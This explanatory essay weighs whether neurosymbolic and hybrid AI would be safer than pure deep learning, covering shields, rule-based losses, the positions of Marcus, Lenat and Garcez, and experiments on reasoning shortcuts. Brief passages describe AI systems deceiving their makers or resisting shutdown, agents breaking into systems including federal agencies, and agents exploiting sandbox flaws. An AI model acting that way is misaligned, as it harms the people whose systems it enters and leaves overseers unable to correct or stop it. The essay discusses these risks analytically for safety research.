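# Would neurosymbolic and hybrid AI be safer than pure deep learning?

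## What are neurosymbolic systems, and what could "safer" mean?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules like those of logic and ordinary computer programs. The field is more than twenty years old, but it has drawn far more attention since neural networks came to dominate AI. Today's leading systems are very large networks whose inner workings even their makers understand poorly, and a number of researchers argue that explicit rules and reasoning would make such systems safer. That claim is hard to judge because people call very different systems "neurosymbolic" and have very different dangers in mind when they say "safer."

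### Symbols, networks and a car at a junction

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements or rules and reasons over them by defined steps. A programmer might write "if the light is red, stop", and the program applies that rule whenever its condition holds. Early AI researchers had high hopes for this approach, but it ran into trouble, partly because describing the world takes so many rules. Asim Munawar of IBM says in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* that attempts to encode all human knowledge by hand have failed. Symbolic AI also handles raw perception badly. A camera produces a grid of brightness values, and nobody has found a practical set of hand-written rules that reliably turns such grids into the statement "the light is red".

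A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains how information passes through the network in layers. In an image network, the early layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without a programmer choosing them.

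A self-driving car approaching a junction has to determine whether to brake. In an end-to-end design, engineers train one large network to turn the camera image directly into a brake command, so there is no obvious place in the program where an engineer could check whether the car has detected a red light. In a hybrid design, the network outputs two named results, "red light" and "pedestrian", and a written rule makes the car stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian on the crossing. Anyone can read the rule, and a programmer can change it without retraining the network.

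### Ways of joining the two

That is only one way to build a hybrid. The computer scientist Henry Kautz set out the best-known classification in a 2020 lecture. Some accounts list five types and others six, because Kautz later split one in two, according to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022). The table applies the six-type version, also used in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), to the junction example.

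| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbols go in and come out, but all the processing is neural | A network takes in a written description of the scene and produces the word "stop" |
| 2 | A symbolic problem-solver is in charge and calls a network for guidance | A program searches over possible manoeuvres, and a network scores them |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic reasoner work side by side | A network reports a red light, and the written rule orders the stop |
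| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the training regime | Engineers use the rule to prepare training examples; only the network drives |
| 5 | Rules become part of the score that training tries to improve | Training penalises the network for failing to stop; only the network drives |
| 6 | Symbolic reasoning takes place inside a neural engine | The network itself works through the traffic rules step by step |

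Type 1 is ordinary deep learning, and Kautz knew of no system that achieved Type 6. Most of the debate about safety is about Types 2 through 5.

Where a network feeds a reasoner (Type 3), the network rarely gives a flat yes or no. Suppose it puts the probability of a red light at 0.6 and of a pedestrian at 0.4. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, give a general recipe for combining such numbers with a rule. Go through every way the world might be, keep the cases in which the rule's condition holds, and add up the network's belief in each of them. For a finite number of cases:

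F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Here φ is the condition "red light or pedestrian", and ω runs over the possible situations. The logic function l equals 1 where the condition is true and 0 where it is false, and b is the network's degree of belief in each situation. If the two events are independent, the beliefs are 0.24 for both together, 0.36 for a red light alone, 0.16 for a pedestrian alone and 0.24 for neither. The condition holds in all but the last, so the answer is 0.24 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.76.

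The same definition covers fuzzy logic, in which statements are true to a degree. One common fuzzy version of "or" adds the two degrees, up to a maximum of 1, so 0.6 and 0.4 give 1. If engineers set the car to stop at any value above 0.8, the fuzzy car stops and the probabilistic car drives on, even though both use the same network and the same written rule.

Building rules into training (Types 4 and 5) works quite differently. Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Engineers can add a term for broken rules:

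total loss = prediction error + λ × rule violation

The weight λ sets how much a violation counts relative to an ordinary error. After training, the running system no longer contains the written rule, only its influence on the network's weights. The car may still usually obey the rule. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, gives nearly the same example, in which a rule in the loss function makes a self-driving car more likely to stop when it should, but only a final reasoning layer guarantees it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A common way to enforce it is a shield, a symbolic layer that checks each action the network proposes and blocks or replaces those that break a rule.

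Some evidence suggests that without either measure, networks do not learn even simple rules from data. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical requirements to a collection of driving videos, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) reports that six of the best models then available broke the requirements more than 90% of the time. Newer models may do better. *ROAD-R* also showed that the requirements could be used to build models that performed better and were certain to comply. But compliance guarantees only that a model's labels are consistent with each other, so a system could comply by correcting "red and green" to "green" and still drive through a red light.

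In a search guided by a network (Type 2), the symbolic part controls the process. Kautz's example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a conventional search explores sequences of moves and a neural network helps judge which are promising. A car built this way would contain a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions (brake, wait, pull away) that achieves a stated goal. The list of permitted actions would be explicit, but the planner would still choose among them using learned scores that nobody can easily interpret.

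A language model that calls a solver or a program does not fit neatly into any of the six types. The model writes a request in code or logic, an ordinary program runs it, and the result goes back to the model. For instance, a language model handling a passenger's request to turn left might query a program containing the traffic rules before it replies. D'Avila Garcez (2025) says in *Neurosymbolic AI* that a language model combined with real symbol manipulation, such as running the code it writes, is neurosymbolic, but that a model does not qualify just because its inputs and outputs are symbols. By that standard, many of the AI agents now in use are hybrids.

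Others define the term differently. De Smet and De Raedt prefer a stricter definition that requires a principled integration of neural learning with logical reasoning. The seminar participants could not agree on whether the learning part has to be neural, how tightly the parts must be joined, or even what counts as a symbol. Munawar thinks systems with distinct neural and symbolic parts are the wrong approach, and his group at IBM has worked on networks in which the two are the same. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects any special mechanism for symbols but wants networks that reason. He told Communications of the ACM, "You can call this neurosymbolic if you want."

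"Hybrid" is therefore better understood as a spectrum than as a category, and the supposed safety benefits depend on where a system sits on it. Marra and colleagues point out that people can inspect how a running system used its rules when the symbolic part stays explicit, but not when training has absorbed the rules into the weights. A result about a car with a shield is not evidence about a car with a rule in its loss function, even if the literature calls both neurosymbolic.

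### Three meanings of "safer"

The most familiar meaning of "safer" is fewer errors in ordinary use, such as a car misreading a traffic light in low sun and driving on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such failures as reliability problems, along with made-up information and flawed computer code. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls them mistakes. According to DeepMind, standard engineering practices such as testing can drastically reduce the risk because there is no adversary. DeepMind also expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misaligned systems. If that is right, a design that only reduces errors improves the part of the problem engineers know best how to handle.

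"Safer" can also mean that people keep better control of a capable system that pursues goals. The fear is that a system will have goals its makers did not intend, and will deceive them or resist being switched off to keep pursuing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this loss of control from everyday malfunction. It would require a system that is able and inclined to undermine oversight, in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

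Driving is poor evidence on this point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) links the difficulty of control to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The paper describes the loss-of-control risk from a future car that drove better than any human as negligible because the car, though autonomous and intelligent, could only drive. Even if a hybrid car never ran a red light, engineers would still know very little about how a general-purpose agent with the same architecture would respond to an attempt to shut it down.

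"Safer" could also mean less scope for misuse, where the system works as designed and the harm comes from the person using it. Explicit rules could reduce misuse, for instance by blocking certain requests, but they could also make it easier. A car that always follows its written rules will still follow them after someone with access deletes the word "pedestrian". *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a similar tension in AI more widely. It argues that many current techniques for alignment, which means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although this conflict is avoidable in principle. Better control may therefore increase the risk of misuse, and a study that measures only one of them will miss the trade-off.

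### Understandable, verifiable, controllable

People who argue that hybrids are safer usually claim that symbols make a system understandable, verifiable or controllable. A system is understandable if people can tell what its internal parts represent and why it acts as it does. It is verifiable if someone can prove, under stated assumptions, that it meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must or must not do. It is controllable if people can monitor it while it runs, and correct or stop it.

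The junction example shows how easily a system can have one of these without another. Suppose the car logs "red light, therefore stop". That entry accurately describes what the rule did, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at "red light". Marra and colleagues note that neurosymbolic explanations in general are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not by themselves explain the neural part. The network might even have learned to classify pedestrians as "red light", since both lead to a stop.

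A proof has a similar limit. An engineer could prove that the brake comes on whenever the "red light" symbol is true. The proof would hold however opaque the network was, and even if the network missed every red light, because it covers only the step from the symbol to the brake. It also wouldn't show that stopping is always the right thing to require. Casper and Mindermann distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of users and society.

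A system can be controllable without a readable log or a proof. A self-driving car trained end to end is controllable in one important respect if it has a good emergency brake, even though nobody can explain its decisions or prove much about them. A proven rule can also reduce control. If a shield blocks all movement at a red light and allows no override, the driver cannot pull forward to let an ambulance through.

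## Who says hybrid systems would be safer, and why?

The best-known advocate of hybrid AI is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. He first argued for hybrid AI because he thought it would be more reliable, and he now uses that argument to say that companies should stop building AI around language models. Other advocates point to the record of steps that a logical reasoner leaves, the precision of logic as a language for instructing machines, or the way engineers build secure software.

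### Marcus's case, from 2020 to 2026

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, called for "robust" AI, which people could count on to apply its knowledge in unfamiliar situations as an ordinary adult would. To illustrate what was missing, he described a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. All the training examples are even numbers, which end in 0. For example, the network receives 1010 and must return 1010. It then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person would have spotted the rule "output equals input" and applied it to any number.

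Marcus proposed that researchers first build hybrid architectures, then give them large stores of knowledge about the world, improve their reasoning over that knowledge, and finally get them to build "cognitive models", which are running records of who and what is present in a situation and what has happened to them. He argued that safety and reliability depend on this sort of causal understanding, but he did not promise that the programme would produce it. He called hybrid architectures necessary but not sufficient for robust intelligence, and added in a footnote that even a reliable system is not automatically trustworthy, because its values matter too.

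The 2020 argument is mostly about preventing errors, and some of its evidence is out of date. Several examples came from GPT-2, an early language model that lost track of clothes left at the dry cleaner's, and current models solve far harder problems. Marcus made a more durable point the following year in the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). A programmer can tell a database to return every record with a certain postcode, because the database stores postcodes in a searchable form. Marcus said that language models have no interpretable inner structure of this kind. He described a trial of GPT-3 as a suicide-prevention counsellor, in which a user asked whether to kill themselves and the model replied, "I think you should." Engineers would normally add a check to block such replies, but they had no label inside the model to search for.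 A list of forbidden words would not have helped either, because those four words are harmless in most conversations.

By December 2025 Marcus was basing his argument on control. "You can't really align them," he said of language models in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Models hallucinate even when told not to, and an instruction not to harm humans is no more binding. An instruction in a prompt is more text for the network to process. It changes how likely each output is, but no separate part of the program enforces it. By contrast, the written rule in the self-driving car applies the brake whenever "red light" is true, whichever action the network scored highest.

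Rules lose much of this advantage when the instruction is "don't harm humans". A program can enforce that only if it can identify which actions are harmful, and nobody has written a usable definition of harm. Engineers would probably have to train a network to recognise it, and the rule would then be only as reliable as the network. Explicit rules work best where the condition is easy to state and detect, which is not true of many of the dangers people fear most.

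Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, called for a public boycott and for a pause on "incorrigible AI", by which he meant AI that people cannot trust or align. (Safety researchers usually use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.) He argued that classical, deterministic AI follows instructions reliably, and that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. He blamed the danger on systems built around a probabilistic language model. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that AI agents had broken into a series of systems, including those of several US federal agencies.

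Marcus thinks human extinction is unlikely, but he worries about catastrophes such as AI-generated pathogens, wars that AI disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. Someone could cause several of these deliberately, and a system that reliably followed every instruction would be very useful to that person. More obedient AI would therefore do much more to prevent the accidents on his list than to prevent the attacks.

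Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the approach is "not a panacea", only a starting point, and that even Claude Code, a programming agent that impressed him, still makes plenty of mistakes. In his September essay, he also seems to ask for more than a hybrid, because he demands determinism. A system in which ordinary code makes the decisions and calls a language model might meet that demand, but a language model that decides when to call a calculator presumably would not, even though it is also neurosymbolic on a broad definition.

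### A record of every step

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what a trustworthy symbolic system might look like. Doug Lenat's company, Cycorp, spent four decades and about 2,000 person-years on Cyc, a program that reasons over tens of millions of hand-written statements and rules, most of them common sense.

In their worked example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the person is smiling. It has a few rules of thumb: people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the rules, one pair at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. The assumption must be false, so Cyc concludes that the person is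 smiling. These steps also serve as the explanation. Cyc records the source of every fact and rule it used, so an auditor who disagrees with a conclusion can look for the faulty fact or rule.

Lenat and Marcus want the same openness for ethics. One of the 16 capabilities they require of a trustworthy AI is a set of explicit principles that everyone the system affects can inspect. They accept that such principles conflict. For example, a doctor who puts a dislocated shoulder back into place causes pain to help the patient. The system would therefore have to reason about which principle should take priority.

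A full record of readable steps makes mistakes easier to trace, but does not by itself make them rare. Almost all of Cyc's rules are true only by default (parents do not always smile, for example), and Lenat and Marcus describe the result of its reasoning as a strong argument, not a proof. They also warn that long chains can go wrong. If each step in a chain holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of 100 steps hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and Cyc often produces arguments that long. Cyc compensates by collecting arguments for and against each answer and preferring the more specific ones.

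Cyc also handles ordinary language poorly, which is why Lenat and Marcus want to combine it with a language model. The model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, and Cyc could check claims in the model's output. They describe a trial of the first idea, in which GPT-3 translated a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right, but it had the date, rather than the person, touching the object. Newer models would probably do better, but a mistake like this could still lead Cyc to reason correctly, with a complete record of its steps, from a mistranslated statement.

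Outsiders have had little chance to test the claims made for Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and says it had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp.

### Logic as a language for instructing networks

D'Avila Garcez would keep neural networks as the foundation, and his broad definition of the field would count many of today's AI agents as hybrids. *AI beyond ChatGPT* (Garcez, 2025) proposes that engineers repeatedly pause training, extract logical rules that describe what the network has learned, reason about those rules, and build the corrected knowledge back into the network before training resumes. Safety would come from verifiable descriptions of the network's parts. He offers this as an alternative to the usual method of alignment, in which people rate a model's outputs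 and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. He considers that method too expensive, and unethical because it exposes the raters to disturbing material. In a later article he calls his alternative "alignment via knowledge sharing".

His larger aim is accountability. Regulators, auditors and journalists can do little with billions of weights, but they can question a rule. His case study is a network that predicted which online gamblers were at risk of harm. Researchers extracted rules from it and used them to look for indirect gender bias. The quality of such an audit depends on how closely the rules match the network, known as fidelity. If the rules describe the network's behaviour in 95% of cases, the auditor learns nothing from them about the other 5%, where the problems may be.

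*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* makes a bolder claim: formal logic is the "vital interface" through which people should guide networks and understand them, because ordinary language is too ambiguous. In the method it describes, a user puts a logical statement to a trained network and gets back a number for how far the network satisfies it. One such statement concerns fairness:

for all x and y with Risk(x) = Risk(y): G(x) ↔ G(y)

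Here x and y are people from different groups, and G is the outcome the network gives them. The statement means that people with equal risk should get the same outcome. If the network satisfies it poorly, the user can add it as a constraint in the next round of training and query the network again.

Both proposals put rules into training, which encourages compliance but does not guarantee it, as with the car that had a rule in its loss function. Their evidence also comes from a fairly easy kind of case. Equal treatment at equal risk can be written in one line of logic, and anyone with the data can measure it. Nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive its operators", and an audit of a gambling model offers little guidance on how to write one.

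### Restricting how a system is built

Another argument comes from computer security. Engineers who want a complex program to be secure restrict how they build it from the start, rather than trying to secure an arbitrary program later. Proving that a program is secure can be fairly easy if it was written in a well-designed formal language using familiar patterns, but proving even a modest fact about an unknown program from the internet can be close to impossible. A language model with 175 billion weights is more like the unknown program, because training selected its weights for performance, not ease of analysis.

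Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, similarly complains that modern AI consists of giant, inscrutable matrices of numbers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a statement to US senators that people are free to examine the internals of these systems but will find them largely impossible to understand. He added that language models probably acquire human-like objectives from imitating humans, and that nobody can determine what those objectives are.

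The dispute is over whether a readable alternative could exist. Hardly anyone now expects programmers to enter by hand every fact a capable system needs, such as that tyres are usually black, so the system would have to learn most of what it knows. Safety would require people to understand both the learning procedure and what it produces. GPT-3 met only the first requirement, because its simple training procedure produced 175 billion numbers that are hard to read. So far, the approaches that come closest to meeting both, such as Cyc and the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, have performed worse than neural networks on nearly every measure of ability. Some critics conclude that the world is too complicated for any readable model to capture.

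The security argument also only partly supports hybrids. A network inside a hybrid is just as hard to analyse as the same network on its own, so security improves only to the extent that the carefully built part controls what the system does. In the online forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one commenter says that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but still calls the lack of alignment research on such systems a big mistake.

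### The argument in seven premises

These advocates disagree about design, but their arguments fit a common pattern.

| | Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot reliably understand or control large neural networks | Research on interpreting networks; break-ins and other failures by AI agents |
| 2 | The symbols in a hybrid mean what their labels say | Experiments on reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gets right answers from symbols with unintended meanings |
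| 3 | Symbolic reasoning stays readable in a large and capable system | Experience with very large rule bases and programs |
| 4 | People can prove or enforce that the system follows its rules | Formal verification; tests of shields |
| 5 | The written rules and goals capture what people want | Cases in which a system met its stated goal in a way nobody intended |
| 6 | Explicit goals and planning do not create greater dangers than they remove | Theory and experiments on agents that seek power or avoid shutdown |
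| 7 | The benefits survive when a network handles perception or language | Controlled comparisons; the record of hybrids in use |

Therefore, the argument runs, a hybrid would be safer than pure deep learning.

Modest claims require only some of these premises. To show that a shield stops a car from running red lights, an engineer needs a reliable "red light" symbol and a rule that always applies, but can ignore power-seeking. The claim that a *general-purpose* hybrid agent would be easier to control requires all seven premises to hold for the same system.

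### Does determinism make AI safe?

If classical AI such as search engines and route planners has a clean record, as Marcus's comparison suggests, the reason is probably other features of these systems, not determinism. The comparison therefore probably can't replace establishing each premise separately.

A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input and starting state. Chatbots are usually not deterministic, because the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the program picks one partly at random. If the program instead always takes the most probable word, as in d'Avila Garcez's description of language models, the same prompt will produce the same reply, apart from small numerical variations that engineers can eliminate. A model that invents a court case under these settings will invent the same case every time, which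 helps engineers reproduce and study the error but does not protect a lawyer who cites the case.

Marcus's own copying network also shows that a deterministic system can be wrong. Once trained, a standard network of that type has no randomness, and it will turn 1111 into 1110 every time. In 2020 he complained that networks generalise badly, and determinism doesn't fix that.

Deterministic programs can also be extremely hard to predict, even when anyone can read them in a few seconds. One such program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

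Cyc's developers could inspect every part of the system, but they still took decades to discover that one part was useless. Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, and for most of its history it also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. In a footnote, Lenat says his team eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row to the theorem prover had timed out, and that this had been going on for decades. They switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

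Randomness alone does not make a system dangerous. If a car chooses at random between two safe routes, its unpredictability hardly matters.

The good record of Marcus's examples probably owes more to their limited powers than to symbolic reasoning. A route planner can only return a route, so it can't attack a website however badly its reasoning goes wrong. In 2020 Marcus distinguished narrow systems, which do a single task extremely well, from the robust general intelligence he wanted. Lenat and Marcus observe that calculators and calendar apps lack almost all of the 16 capabilities they list, and that people trust these tools anyway because they understand what to trust them with. The examples are also not clearly symbolic, since modern search and recommendation engines rely heavily on neural networks. A fair comparison would need a symbolic agent with internet access, the ability to write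 and run code, and an open-ended task. Classical AI never produced an agent that general, so there is no record to compare.

Marcus could reasonably reply that a route planner is limited because programmers have to decide what classical software can do. Even worms and viruses break into computers because somebody wrote them to do so. A language model can produce any text, including commands that nobody anticipated, and companies connect it to tools that carry those commands out. On this reading, "determinism" loosely describes the sound engineering habit of giving a system only the powers that someone has deliberately chosen. This also explains why a sandbox is a weaker protection than a narrow design. An agent may find a flaw in its sandbox and have the skills to exploit it, which a route planner lacks.

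This argument is strong for narrow systems but weakens as a symbolic system becomes more general. Lenat and Marcus say that within a few steps of reasoning Cyc could reach trillions of trillions of conclusions that nobody entered. A planner with a long list of permitted actions could likewise combine them into plans that nobody foresaw, even if a programmer had approved every action.

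## Do the symbols in a hybrid system mean what their labels say?

The symbols in a hybrid system do not necessarily match their labels. A programmer can call a symbol "red light", but the name does not affect what the program computes, and a network that learns to supply the symbol may use it for something else. In some experiments, hybrid systems have given almost entirely correct answers while getting almost none of the underlying symbols right. The most dependable remedy is for people to label the concepts by hand, which many hybrids were meant to avoid.

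### Names that do no work

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that a programmer rename such a procedure G0034 and then see whether anyone still believed it understood something.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same test to causal models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but replacing them with random strings would not change the program's calculations. The same diagram could describe equally well how the season affects Wentworth's bedroom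 temperature and exercise, which affect his sleep and then his productivity the next day.

Wentworth thinks interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, as researchers do when they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. Typing "tree" next to a node doesn't make that connection, and finding out what the node tracks would take the same kind of investigation. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because an unlabelled network at least doesn't give people the false impression that they understand it.

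Wentworth is right about names, but his argument is weaker when people build the connection between a symbol and the world themselves. If engineers wire a calibrated speedometer to a variable called "speed", the variable tracks speed because of the wiring, whatever its name. One commenter on his post similarly objected that the problem comes from learning, since a neural network would also be readable if someone chose each neuron's meaning in advance and set the weights to match. Most hybrids still have this problem, because their symbols come from a network that learned to produce them.

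### Two bits, read backwards

Engineers often train a hybrid only on final answers. They show it a street scene and the correct action, for example, without saying whether the scene contains a pedestrian. The network has to work out for itself when to report each concept. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a formal definition of what can go wrong, which they call a reasoning shortcut. A network p is a shortcut if it meets two conditions:

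L(p) = max L(p′), and p(C | X) ≠ p\*(G | X)

L measures how well the whole system, rules included, predicts the training answers. The first condition means that no other version of the network, p′, would predict them better. In the second condition, p(C | X) is the probability that the network assigns to each set of concepts C given input X, and p\*(G | X) is the corresponding probability for the true concepts G. A shortcut therefore predicts the training answers as well as any version of the network could, but with the wrong concepts. Further training on the same answers does not correct it, because L cannot improve.

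Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits, one at a time, and a rule reports whether the readings differ. Engineers train the system on all four possible pairs, labeled only as same or different. If the network always reads a given bit the same way, there are four ways it could read 0 and 1.

| Reads a written 0 as | Reads a written 1 as | Answer for 00 and 11 | Answer for 01 and 10 | Every answer right? |
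|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | same | different | yes |
| 1 | 0 | same | different | yes |
| 0 | 0 | same | same | no |
| 1 | 1 | same | same | no |

Training rules out the last two options but cannot distinguish the first from the second, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. More examples would not help, because the training data already include every possible pair.

Marconato and his co-authors also showed how to count the mappings that survive training:

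number that fit = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

The sum runs over every mapping α from true concepts to learned ones. β applies the rule, and the bracket is 1 if the learned concepts always lead to the right answer and 0 otherwise. Of the mappings that give 1, one is intended and the rest are shortcuts. In the example, two mappings give 1, so there is one shortcut.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly when the network has more freedom. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) consider a network that sees both bits in a single image and can read them as a pair. This network has 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. It can read 00 as either 00 or 11 without affecting the answer, and it has two such choices for each of the four pairs, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings give the right answers and 15 of them are shortcuts.

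Whether a shortcut works depends on the rule as much as on the network. If the system has to report the *sum* of two bits that it reads one at a time, the backwards reading fails because it turns 0 + 0 into 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in which exchanging two concepts leaves every required result unchanged, so training cannot distinguish them. A very loose rule can also allow a trivial solution. Marra and colleagues describe a system that is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0.

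### The car becomes an ambulance

The rule for the car at the junction has this symmetry too, so a network that outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians will still stop the car every time it should. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine engineers reusing such a network in an autonomous ambulance and adding a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on. The rules are sensible and the program applies them correctly, and a proof that the vehicle always stops when the network outputs "pedestrian" would still hold.

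This mistake may do no harm until someone changes the rules. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that shortcuts don't reduce the accuracy of the final answers or their compliance with the rules. An engineer who only wants the original car to stop in the original conditions could ignore the problem. But it undermines the benefits that make hybrids attractive for safety. An investigator who trusts the car's log will think the car stopped for a red light when it actually stopped for a child. And an engineer who edits one readable rule may cause a catastrophic change in the car's behavior when they expected a small and predictable one.

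### Right answers, wrong concepts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three well-known ways of joining networks and rules. DeepProbLog passes the network's probabilities to a logical reasoner, semantic loss penalises rule violations during training, and logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic. One task was to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination, and the researchers trained new networks until they had 30 with near-perfect scores for each method. On the first task, all of these networks had learned shortcuts. On the second, 97% of the networks trained with DeepProbLog had learned them, as had 83% of those trained with semantic loss and 100% of the logic tensor networks.

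Making the network process each bit or digit separately eliminated the shortcuts in both tasks, but it was not enough when the training data had gaps. In a harder version of the addition task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers also tried DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes in which a system must choose among four actions using 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there.

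| Task | System | Final answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 of 100 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| | Concept bottleneck model with concept labels | 70.8 | 62.1 |

These networks scored near zero on concepts, while random guessing would score about 10. They scored below chance because they had learned a consistent code in which almost every digit stood for a different one, and this code happened to give the right sums.

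The driving result is less dramatic but more relevant. Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score, because even a system given concept labels scored only about 60. Some of the concepts are evidently hard to see or badly labelled. The difference of about 21 points between the two versions of DeepProbLog is a better guide to how much the network loses when it learns from only the rules and the correct actions.

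The last row of the table also weakens the case for hybrids. It shows a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then computes an answer from them with a simple learned formula instead of written rules. The model chose actions about as well as DeepProbLog and predicted concepts far better than the version of DeepProbLog without labels. In this comparison, the symbols got their meaning from human labels, and the logic contributed little.

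Agents can learn shortcuts too. The 2025 overview describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Since the game requires both objects and their order doesn't matter, the agent's symbols for "pickaxe" and "gem" can end up swapped. The swap doesn't affect its performance in the original game, but it can cause trouble when engineers reuse the symbols for other tasks.

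Pure neural networks are not clearly better at learning concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a set of test tasks for both kinds of system and concluded that learning high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" in each. The formal definition of a shortcut doesn't apply to a pure network, which has no written rules to satisfy, but such a network can still fail to distinguish pedestrians from red lights internally. The evidence therefore shows that adding named symbols does not by itself improve a system's concepts, though hybrids have not been shown to have worse concepts than pure networks.

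Most of these experiments used networks that learned their concepts from scratch, which is not how engineers would build a capable system today. A large model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures can probably already recognise pedestrians. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect such training to prevent some shortcuts, because it works like a mixture of concept labels and practice on many tasks. They also cite 2025 studies in which vision-language models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, and in which language models wrote programs that gave accurate answers despite being full of badly defined symbols. Newer models may do better at both, but accurate answers alone will not show that they do.

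### Information that leaks past the label

In a concept bottleneck model, a symbol can have the right meaning and also carry hidden information. Suppose a model's only concept is "red light", reported as a probability. It gives 0.95 for a red light, 0.01 for a green light and an empty road, and 0.20 for a green light with a pedestrian crossing. If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the model detects red lights perfectly. But the next stage of the model receives the exact number and can learn to brake at anything above 0.1, so the car also stops for pedestrians, even though the model has no labeled concept for them.

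Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found that learned concepts often carry information beyond their definitions, and that the obvious ways to prevent this do not fully work. Rounding each probability to yes or no would stop the leakage in the example, but the car would then drive into the pedestrian unless someone added the missing concept.

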